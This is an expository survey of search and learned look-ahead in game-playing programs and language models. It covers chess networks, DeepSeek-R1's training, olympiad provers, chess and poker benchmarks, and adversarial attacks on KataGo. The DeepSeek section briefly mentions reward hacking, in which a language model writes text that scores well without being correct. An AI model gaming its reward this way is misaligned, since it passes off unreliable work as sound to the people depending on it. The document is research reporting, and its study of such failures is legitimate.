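### Internal look-ahead and explicit search

These experiments show that some networks represent future moves and that these representations affect the next move. Those networks have therefore learned to do part of what search does. None of the experiments shows a general tree search that can look further ahead when given more time.

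The chess network runs its 15 layers once, whether the position is trivial or needs a ten-move calculation. The Sokoban network can run for longer, but the benefit soon stops. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted its output for larger grids and tested it on long zig-zag corridors. It solved those up to 15 squares a side but failed from 16 on, however many waiting steps they allowed. It later solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, but only after the researchers had multiplied the weights that extend its routes by 1.4. A tree search needs only more time to look further, and Braun's chess program was still getting stronger at 100,000 searches a move.

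An explicit search also applies the rules of the game to every move it tries, so any checkmate it reaches is real. Jenner and colleagues showed that information about h4 helps the network choose the knight move, but not that the network builds and checks the position after each move.

Explicit search is also easier for people to inspect than look-ahead inside a network. A search program can print the line it expects and the number of visits each move received, and anyone can play through that line on a board. Large searches visit too many positions for a person to review, and the scores at the ends of the lines may come from a network that nobody fully understands, but the moves themselves are readable. Researchers needed thousands of selected puzzles and a specially trained probe to read a single follow-up move out of Leela's network. Even then, the network may play something else, as the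 overridden puzzles show, whereas AlphaZero's search plays the move it visited most.

The full Leela engine combines explicit search with learned look-ahead, since it runs a network that already contains some look-ahead on each new position in the search tree. Sandmann and colleagues gave the engine increasing amounts of search on the overridden puzzles, and with enough search it found the solutions. It needed more search when it took its move probabilities from the final layer instead of the layer before. But the final layer helped on puzzles that the network already solved.

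## Language models: search around the model and reasoning inside it

Leela's network runs once for each move, but a language model runs its network once for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and each run can use everything written so far. The model can therefore work through continuations in its own text before answering. This meant that the builders of language models, like game programmers before them, could either run a search program around the model or train the model to do more of the work itself.

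### Three procedures that share a name

People who work on language models use the word "search" for three different procedures:

- In tree search, a program outside the model stores a tree of positions or partial solutions, asks the model for continuations and scores, and returns to whichever branch looks most promising.
- In sampling, the model writes many complete answers independently and a selector picks one. The selector can be a majority vote, a proof checker, a set of software tests or another model.
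- In a chain of reasoning, the model writes one long text before its answer. It can try an idea, find a mistake and start again, but no outside program keeps score or forces it to go back.

Only tree search corresponds to what Stockfish and AlphaZero do. Sampling several answers never looks further along a promising line, because no answer builds on another. A chain of reasoning can include look-ahead if it works out what follows from several candidate moves, but it can also be a single calculation from start to finish.

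### A board-game model with both kinds of search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared a tree search run by an outside program with one that the model writes out as text. They trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, built like Google's Gemini models, only on text records of chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. The chess data had 3.1 billion positions and 54.3 billion moves scored by Stockfish.

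The model, MAV, receives a position and a move as text. In one call it writes the position that follows, lists the legal moves, and predicts the chance of winning with each. It updated the position correctly almost every time on chess puzzles, and 99.6 percent of the time on random boards that could never arise in a game.

For external search, Schultz and colleagues put MAV inside a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's. MAV supplied both the rules and the evaluations, so the search needed no chess software. The search based its exploration probabilities on MAV's five highest-scored moves, but spread 5 percent evenly over all legal moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, even a move outside the top five kept a probability of about 1 in 600. The program dropped any branch where it could not read MAV's text as a position.

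| MAV's simulations a move | Rating within the tournament | Rating fitted to a public engine list | Seconds a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,367 | 2,923 | |
| 100 | 1,435 | 2,988 | 40 |
| 250 | 1,542 | 3,088 | 114 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 3,131 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 3,157 | 378 |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 3,209 | 729 |

Search with 2,000 simulations added 340 points on the tournament's own scale and 286 on the fitted one. Each simulation calls the model at most once, so the program looked at no more than 2,000 new positions. That is very few for a chess program, but each one took a lot of computation, and a move took about twelve minutes. Full-strength Stockfish, with two seconds a move in the same tournament, still rated 265 points higher on the fitted scale. Schultz and colleagues warn that the fitted ratings of the searching versions are inaccurate, because the public list comes from blitz games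 and these versions could not play that fast.

The gain at 500 simulations, about 210 to 225 points, is roughly half of what 400 simulations added to Leela in ChessBench's tournament. The scales differ, but running simulations in parallel probably explains part of the shortfall. To save time, the program ran 16 simulations at once, so each started without the results of the other 15. Schultz and colleagues found that the program always played better with smaller batches.

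Search also helped in the other games. Running 100 simulations added 244 points in Connect Four and 171 in Hex. These two gains are somewhat inflated, because the versions without search used a cruder way of turning the model's predictions into a score. In chess, that difference alone accounted for about 50 points.

For internal search, the researchers removed the outside program. They wrote small minimax trees as text, with scores from Stockfish, and trained MAV further on a mixture of 40 percent trees and 60 percent ordinary examples. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each step and how many steps to look ahead. The model then writes the whole tree, including the scores passed back to the root, and finishes with a move. In one example, MAV's first list ranked the wrong move first. After extending its three best candidates by one step, the model switched to a capture on g6, the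 only winning move.

The largest trees tested had four moves at each step and a depth of two, or 20 positions beyond the starting one. Playing strength rose steadily with the length of the text, but Schultz and colleagues show this as a curve and do not list the ratings. They stopped these games once either side was 12 pawns ahead, because the model sometimes failed to finish won positions. The internal results are therefore less complete than the external ones, and they cover trees about a hundredth of the size.

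The written tree is structured like a real search, and in 99.6 percent of nearly 6,000 positions it exactly matched the structure specified in the prompt. The whole procedure takes a single call, but the size of the tree limits it. With four moves at each step, every extra level makes the text about four times longer, and the model has to produce all of it, while an outside program can stop following a bad line after one visit.

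MAV needed billions of positions scored by a strong engine. No such engine exists for general conversation, and Schultz and colleagues say that how to build a good value function for that setting is an open question.

### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem when it built its reasoning model R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces how several AI projects developed, the team tried Monte Carlo tree search over tokens early on and dropped it, partly because the value model guiding the search was hard to train. That model has to score unfinished text in fine detail. Without good scores, the search could not find better answers for the language model to learn from, so the training loop that had worked for AlphaZero did not work here. A tree of tokens is also far wider than a chess tree, because a chess player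 chooses among about 30 moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands.

The team also dropped models that reward each step of the reasoning. It is hard to say where one step of an argument ends, and harder to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Training against a learned reward model also leads to reward hacking, in which the language model produces text that scores well without being right.

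*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes what the company trained instead. The first version, R1-Zero, learned from final answers alone:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning first.
2. A simple program checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs the code against tests. It also checks that the answer follows the required format.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
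4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and, leaving format aside, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 15 are right, each right answer gets only +0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

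Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its own steps and tried alternatives, although the training rewarded only correct answers in the right format. DeepSeek then trained R1 in further stages, including on examples of readable reasoning, to make the text more readable and the model more useful outside mathematics and code.

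AlphaZero's network learns to copy its own search, which plays better than the network alone. R1-Zero has no stronger system to copy and learns only from which of its own attempts succeeded, much as the Generals.io program learned only from wins and losses.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero still gained from sampling at test time. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 77.9 to 86.7 percent when it wrote 16 answers to each problem and the most common one counted. Voting works when the wrong answers are scattered. Seven right answers out of 16 win if the other nine are all different, but they lose if the other nine make the same mistake, and more samples then only make the wrong answer more certain to win. The 8.8-point gain took 16 times the computation and was small next to the 62 points that training had added.

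Tree search over text may still work despite DeepSeek's failure with it. *DeepSearch* (2025) came out months after R1 and used a modified Monte Carlo tree search over whole reasoning steps instead of tokens, which makes the tree much narrower. It also chooses the next branch from all the open ends of the tree, whereas AlphaZero starts every simulation at the root. DeepSeek itself used tree search in a related project, *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which combined a language model with Monte Carlo tree search to write proofs in Lean. Lean is a formal language in which a computer checks every step, so the search did not depend on a learned judge to decide whether a finished proof was right.

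### Olympiad proofs in Lean and in prose

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the best-known prover of this kind, combines a language model with AlphaZero's training method. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes its search tree, in which each node is a proof state (what remains to be proved) and each branch is a tactic (a command that changes that state). Visit counts at the root guide the choice of the next tactic, as in AlphaZero.

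Proof search needs a kind of node that the game programs did not have. In a proof by induction that n³ − n is always divisible by 3, a tactic replaces the goal with two smaller ones, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1. The program has to prove both, so it treats the pair as an "AND node". The nearest equivalent in chess is the opponent's turn, since a winning move has to work against every reply.

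Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports the result that made AlphaProof known. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. The two programs together scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

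The programs had easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours. During those days, AlphaProof did not only search. It also generated variations of each contest problem, proved them, and trained itself on the proofs until it found a full solution. Its score therefore reflects both search and problem-specific training, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. According to Nature Asia (2025), they acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

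By then the leading labs had changed their approach. At the 2025 olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and reached the gold level. Jurnalul.ro's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that they solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold.

The rise from 28 to 35 points does not show that prose reasoning beats formal search, because the underlying language models had improved for a year and the problems were different. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that kept formal search and reached the same level on the same 2025 problems. The system reasons informally to propose intermediate results, called lemmas, translates them into Lean, and runs a proof search to fill in the steps.

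Dividing the work this way makes sense because the two parts fail in different ways. A model writing prose can leave a gap that reads well, and somebody has to find it. Lean rejects proofs with gaps, but a search over tactics alone may never find the idea that makes a hard problem manageable. Lean also checks only the formal statement, so if the translation misstates the problem, a valid proof will be of the wrong statement. This is one reason translating the problems by hand was an advantage for AlphaProof.

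In July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored all 42 points, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to answer by a deadline without human help. An investor claimed perfect scores for four more models, but Jurnalul.ro notes that AI agents, not the olympiad's organizers, graded those. Press reports don't describe the systems' methods, so they can't show whether formal search played any part.

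Formal search was still used in 2026 to produce proofs that a computer can check. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a trained model proposes tactics and a tree search expands them and backtracks on failure. The paper also uses tree search, guided by an AI agent. Tree search has become optional for contests that accept prose, but it is still useful for machine-checked proofs because it can use exact feedback at every step.

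### Chess without an engine

General language models play chess far worse than MAV, even though they use the same type of network. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models play complete games. At each turn a model could retrieve the board or the legal moves, or make a move. It received no record of earlier moves. The first opponent chose its moves at random. Models without special training for reasoning won less than 1 percent of their games against it and lost 72 percent by failing to follow the format, for example by not supplying a legal move within the allowed attempts. Reasoning models won 45 percent on average.

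The highest-rated model, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting, reached about 758 on a scale tied to Chess.com, slightly above the average player there. Longer reasoning clearly helped OpenAI's o4-mini. At the low setting, 11.2 percent of its moves cut its chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, and 10.8 percent matched Stockfish's preferred move. At the medium setting, those figures were 4.2 and 19.5 percent.

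Those models are from 2025. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October 2026 on 559 Lichess puzzles. The puzzles are one to five moves long and range from easy to very hard. Each prompt gave the position and the list of legal moves, and the model had to find every move of the solution.

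| Model | Tokens written for each position | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 944 | 55.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 8,227 | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% |

Across models, the length of the reasoning predicts little about puzzle scores. Flash Lite wrote 14 tokens, barely more than the move itself, and solved almost as many puzzles as Luna did with 1,500. A model's existing knowledge of chess seems to matter more than how long it reasons. The table leaves out the strongest models of 2026 because Lesort and colleagues wanted inexpensive ones. The puzzle scores can't be converted into a rating or compared with the scores of 90 percent and above that chess networks reach on other puzzle sets.

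The kind of reinforcement learning that worked for R1 has so far been less effective for chess. Lesort and colleagues cite an experiment in which it stalled after reaching 25 to 30 percent of puzzles solved. The researchers who ran it suspected that ordinary language models don't keep track of the board well enough for the training to build on. MAV, whose training included billions of examples of how a move changes a position, supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

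### Poker against a program that solves as it plays

Poker tests a different weakness. GTO Wizard, which sells poker training software, lets outside programs play two-player no-limit hold'em against its AI. The AI learned by self-play and computes its strategy during the hand, as Libratus did in the later betting rounds. In 2022 the AI beat Slumbot, which looks up a strategy prepared in advance, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands.

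In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each in March 2026. The models received each hand's history as text and had no calculators or other tools. A statistical method removed much of the luck from the results. In the table, time per hand is the total running time divided by 5,000.

| Player | Result, big blinds per 100 hands | Seconds a hand |
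|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 | 321 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 | 458 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 ± 3.9 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 | 14 |
| Folding whenever possible | −64.6 ± 3.3 | |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 | 9 |

Every model lost. GPT-4, from 2023, lost much more than a player who always folds, while the best models of early 2026 lost about a quarter as much as the always-folding player. These scores are already dated, since Lesort and colleagues could test GPT-5.6 Luna by October. The four human specialists who faced Libratus lost 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The models played a different program, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best models lose to a strong solver at something like the rate that human experts once did.

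More reasoning improved results little at the top of the table. GPT-5.3 took three and a half times as long at its highest setting as at the next one down, but its improvement of 2.2 big blinds is within the margin of error. Libratus averaged 13 seconds a hand.

Provost and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and found that GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its own hands, taking cards of different suits for the same suit or the reverse, and carried the error through the hand. A poker solver can't make this mistake, because it stores the cards exactly. The models also chose an action for the hand they held without considering the other hands they might have played the same way. GPT-5.3 reraised before the shared cards were dealt only with its best hands, so an attentive opponent could have folded everything weaker. A solver avoids this because it sets the probabilities of its actions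 for all possible hands together.

The benchmark hardly penalizes such predictable play, because GTO Wizard's AI does not adapt to its opponent. It wins chips when a model chooses a bad action, but not when the model chooses reasonable actions at the wrong frequencies. A loss of 16 big blinds therefore probably understates how much an opponent that studied the model could win.

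## Why search added strength, and what it did not repair

Search made programs stronger in most of the games covered so far. Three general explanations are that looking ahead exposes errors in the score of the current position, that the right answers may be too complicated for a network to hold, and that computation during play can replace computation during training. Each explanation depends on conditions that don't always hold, and attacks on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, exposed weaknesses that search did not repair.

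### Errors that show up further down the tree

An evaluation function often misjudges a position because the decisive event is still a few moves away. The bishop in Berliner's example looked safe until the pawns closed in. Search scores positions after that event, and when a line ends in checkmate, it uses the known result instead of an estimate.

Searching deeper helps only if the scores further down the tree are a better guide than the score at the root. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), several researchers in the early 1980s, including Dana Nau and Judea Pearl, studied artificial games where the deeper scores are not a better guide. In those games, minimax chooses worse moves the deeper it searches.

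A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every position has two legal moves, and the evaluation mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, in a random 10 percent of positions. The program scores the positions after each of its two moves:

- If both moves lose, minimax reports a win whenever the evaluation gets either one wrong, which happens 19 percent of the time.
- If one move wins and the other loses, minimax reports a loss only when the evaluation misses the win and gets the loss right, which happens 9 percent of the time.
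- If both moves win, the evaluation has to miss both, which happens 1 percent of the time.

The effect of a deeper search depends on how often each case comes up. Suppose the results at the ends of the lines are independent and the player to move is winning in 62 percent of positions, a share that then stays the same at every level of the tree. One ply of search then raises the average error rate from 10 percent to about 11.7 percent. Smaller error rates grow proportionally faster, by almost a quarter with each ply. An evaluation that is wrong in 1 percent of positions at every depth gives a wrong result about 7.5 percent of the time after a ten-ply search.

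Real games differ because neighbouring positions resemble each other. A player who is a queen ahead usually has many winning moves, so the third case is common and a stray error rarely changes the result. *Research Re* (2024) makes the general point that minimax gains little from depth unless a position's value correlates strongly with the values of the positions one move later. It also cites several studies that link deeper search to better play.

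Nau and colleagues combined the competing explanations in 2010. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, they found that the problem is worst when a game has many legal moves, when nearby positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation can give only a few different scores. They also found it was not widespread in real games, although it can occur in parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits.

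*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a 1985 paper that Abramson later reposted (2013), tested one program with two evaluation functions. The first recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, and deeper search made the program worse. The second recognized wins at various depths, and deeper search no longer made the program worse. This was only one experiment, but it suggests that exact results scattered through the tree make a search less vulnerable to errors in its evaluations. Chess is closer to the second case, since checkmate can end the game at almost any point.

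Learned evaluation functions did not bring the problem back. Stockfish passes its network's scores up the tree by minimax. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) reports that Athénan, which also uses minimax, won 57 gold medals in six years at the Computer Olympiad, an annual contest for game programs. Athénan repeatedly extends the line it currently rates best. One version then plays the move it chose most often during the search, as AlphaZero does in matches. Cohen-Solal argues that this protects the program from evaluation errors, but the medal count doesn't isolate the effect of that feature.

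### Simple rules, complicated values

Search would be necessary if no network of practical size could encode the correct move for every position. The rules of chess are short, but nobody knows how far a network can compress correct play.

Kefan Dong, Yuping Luo and Tengyu Ma proved in 2020 that the best way to act can be far more complicated than the rules of the problem, at least in decision problems they constructed. In a simplified version, the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each step doubles the number and drops the whole part, which shifts every digit one place to the left, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. Suppose the best action now depends on the twentieth digit.

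- A network that answers directly has to switch between the two actions across 2^20 intervals, or about a million.
- A program that knows the rule can double the number nineteen times and read the first digit.
- A program that looks ahead ten steps and then asks a network needs one that can separate only 1,024 intervals, because the twentieth digit has become the tenth.

In the problems Dong, Luo and Ma studied, the rules are simple, but a network with a fixed number of layers needs exponentially more units as the planning horizon grows. Each step of look-ahead halves what the network has to represent. They also found that a few steps of planning at test time improved agents on simulated robot-control tasks.

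The proof applies only to networks with a limited number of layers. A deeper network could perform one doubling in each layer, much as Leela's network seems to work out some follow-up moves internally. The proof also shows only that such problems exist. A planner benefits only if it has an accurate model of the rules.

Later work found similar limits in a wider class of problems. Hanlin Zhu, Baihe Huang and Stuart Russell showed in 2023 that for many decision problems, small circuits of fixed depth can compute the rules, but computing the best values at fixed depth requires exponentially large circuits. Guhao Feng and Han Zhong found in the same year that for some problems even choosing the best action is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In others, the best action is easy to represent and only its exact value is hard, so a network that proposes moves may need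 less capacity than one that scores positions.

None of these theorems is about chess or Go, but a Go ladder poses the same kind of difficulty. One player chases a group of stones in a zigzag across the board, and a single stone near the far edge can decide whether the group escapes. A search can follow the chase one simple move at a time, but a network has to connect distant parts of the board at once. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a convolutional network predicted the outcome of ladders correctly 59 percent of the time, while a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers did so 80 percent of the time. Part of the weakness therefore came from the network's design.

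The shrinking gains from larger ChessBench networks fit this explanation too, but they can't confirm it. A network may fail because it is too small to represent the answer or because training never found it, and a playing-strength curve doesn't distinguish the two.

### Training more or searching more

The third explanation concerns the amount of computation required. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, where two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He chose Hex because its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, saved them at many stages of training, and tested a selection on a nine-by-nine board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

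On that board, ten times more training computation reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15 at equal strength. The exchange continued until the search had shrunk to a single node, which means no look-ahead. If T is the training computation and s is the computation for each move, the relation is

s₂ = s₁ × (T₁ / T₂)^1.18,

because 10^1.18 is about 15.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalysed Jones's data, gives about 4.12 million arithmetic operations per node for one of his networks. At 64 nodes, it uses about 264 million operations a move. With ten times the training, about 17.6 million would be enough for the same strength. That would cover four nodes with the same network, or one node with a network that needs four times the computation, so 15 times less computation need not mean 15 times fewer nodes. Reducing the search to one node of the original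 network would take about 34 times the training.

Whether the extra training reduces total computation depends on how many games the program will play. Suppose the original training took 10^15 operations, an invented figure. Ten times the training would take another 9 × 10^15 operations and save about 246 million operations per move, so it would reduce the total only after roughly 37 million moves. A player makes at most 41 moves in a game on this board, so the program would have to play at least about 900,000 games. Search would take far less computation for a tournament, but a program that serves millions of users might do better with more training.

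Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take much less computation during play than during training, and he was at first surprised that the two traded off almost equally. He explains that search has to improve only the current decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position the network might meet. Search has to be repeated on every move, though, whereas training is done only once.

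The rate probably differs between games. Jones's best networks matched perfect play, which no chess program is known to have reached. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength rose much more slowly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's Hex data. In Braun's chess experiments, the small distilled network needed about seven to eight times as much arithmetic per move as the full network to play equally well. In poker, the Libratus results suggest that search helps most where extra training brings little improvement.

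Jones varied the amount of search only during play. Jessica Hamrick and colleagues separated the roles of search more fully in 2020 by altering MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. MuZero can use search for three jobs:

- It produces the targets that the network learns to match.
- It chooses actions while the program collects experience, which determines what the network learns from.
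- It chooses actions when the finished program plays.

Hamrick and colleagues switched different uses of search on and off in agents trained on control tasks, Atari games, Sokoban and nine-by-nine Go. Search helped most during learning, when it provided targets for training the policy and chose the actions that generated training data. Adding it at test time usually brought a smaller gain. Shallow trees worked about as well as deep ones, except in the hardest reasoning tasks, such as Go. Search alone did not make the agents generalize well to unfamiliar levels.

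These results differ from the chess and Go figures, where removing search during play lowers strength by hundreds or thousands of points. In an Atari game, one imprecise action often does little harm, and the player can correct it a moment later. In Go, a single mistake can lose the game, and the opponent is trying to provoke one. MuZero also searches with a learned model, whose errors may build up over a long sequence of moves, while AlphaZero uses the exact rules at every step.

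### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to exploit it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). It learns by self-play with AlphaZero's method and uses tree search on every move. Each attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, the attacker could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it had no access to the network's weights.

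The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules, and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched eight positions per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15 percent. A version of the attacker that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88 percent. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

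Researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired version of KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

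| KataGo's search, positions a move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays much better than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions a move. At 10 million, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The figures in the last two rows could be off by more than 10 percentage points either way, but search clearly helped without solving the problem. KataGo gained about 41 Elo points each time its search doubled between 4,096 and 10 million positions. If that continued, it would need to search about 16 times as many positions as that to win half its games, which would take more than 16 hours a move.

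The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings therefore can't describe these results. Poker researchers directly measure the same gap between beating known rivals and being hard to exploit.

### Errors that fill the whole tree

The tree search can do little to correct the network's mistake because the network repeats it almost everywhere in the tree. Averaging reduces scattered errors, but if the network scores a threatened ring as safe in every position, an average over a million positions is as wrong as the first score. The similarity between neighbouring positions, which protects real games from minimax pathology, therefore hurts KataGo here.

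The search gets correct information only when a line reaches the capture or comes close enough for the network to recognize it. Until then, the move that saves the ring scores no better than any other. If the policy also gives that move a low probability, the exploration bonus takes a long time to lead the search to it, as with the one-in-a-thousand move in AlphaZero's search. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the later attacks, conjectured that such low scores keep the search from finding the capture, and asked for a closer study of where the network and the search go wrong.

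More evidence points to the network. Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with one where a single-stone difference broke the ring. KataGo's activations were similar up to layer 25, then diverged strongly in a few parts of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same parts.

Programs that different teams trained separately also make this mistake. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions a move. People later used the attack against several other programs.

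### Defences against the attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training on the problem by starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions with a ring under attack. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that searched only 32 positions a move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions a move.

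Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer networks and tried two other defences. They ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, because several people suspected that convolutional layers judge a group's safety too locally.

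The table gives the results for ring attacks. Each row shows an attacker that researchers had trained further against that particular network.

| Network under attack | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions a move | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 97% | |
| May 2023, 5 months of training on ring positions | 47% | |
| December 2023, a year of it | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024, 17 months of it | 75% | 56% |
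| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer network | | 78% |

The defences can't be ranked from these rows because the attackers differ, but every defended network still lost a large share of its games to a new attacker. Most attackers needed far less computation than the networks they beat, between 9 and 26 percent as much in the rows for 2023 and later. The transformer is an exception because it had trained only briefly, and its attacker's total training was more than four times its own.

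More search helped against every attack, but by very different amounts. One attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round network when the network searched 512 positions a move, and only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Another beat the December 2023 network 91 percent of the time at 512 positions by inducing it to give away two stones for nothing, and this attack also weakened as KataGo searched more. Search is a good defence when it looks far enough ahead to find the consequences of an error. But the strongest ring attacks still worked at 65,536 positions.

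The mixed network that was better at ladders also resisted the original ring attack better, cutting the average chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent. But that test used the known attack. Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack, but that a new one usually succeeds. Their nine-round network beat all the earlier attackers, but their new attackers still used rings, with different shapes and a different small group inside. These variations hardly matter to a human, who can respond by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

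The transformer also fails, so convolutional layers can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with its own weaknesses, so neither side tries to capture a ring in this way during training. Search in training doesn't correct this because it uses the same network to score the positions it reaches, so more computation would produce more examples with the same error.

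Both groups suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using a method that looks for a strategy no opponent can exploit, such as the one behind DeepNash. Neither tested these in Go. Another proposal is to let the program keep learning while an attacker probes it, since all the attacks relied on a frozen copy of KataGo. KataGo has continued to train since May 2024, so these results don't show how its current networks would do against a newly trained attacker.

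## What the game record suggests about scaffolds around AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is everything around the model, such as instructions, tools, memory, control loops and checks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures that respectively select the text the model receives at each step, carry out the model's actions, and determine when the run ends.

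Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, describe two very different scaffolds for programming agents. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line. It never shortens the run's history, so the run stops when the history exceeds the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Anthropic's Claude Code adds separate tools for searching and editing files, a long set of instructions, and compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary.

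In a game program, the scaffold is everything except the learned evaluation and policy. An agent's command line is like the game's exact rules, because it shows what really happens after an action. A loop that tries something, checks it and tries again resembles search. Instructions for approaching a task are closer to Shannon's scoring formula, since both contain people's ideas about what works.

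### What learning replaced

Learning removed three kinds of human knowledge from game programs:

- **Hand-written evaluation.** Stockfish's developers deleted their formula in 2023, three years after adding a network.
- **Records of human games.** AlphaGo trained on them, and AlphaGo Zero did without.
- **Card groupings.** Libratus's blueprint depended on them, and ReBeL replaced the blueprint with networks trained through self-play.

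Stockfish, AlphaZero and ReBeL all kept a search loop and the exact rules of the game, and Stockfish also kept its hand-written pruning rules. However, MuZero learned its own model of the rules, and the Generals.io network plays without search.

### Two readings of the record

One reading of the game record is that game-playing programs keep some hand-built structure even after extensive learning. The best chess programs still search after years of training on billions of positions. By analogy, agents would keep their control loops, memory systems and checking steps however good the models become.

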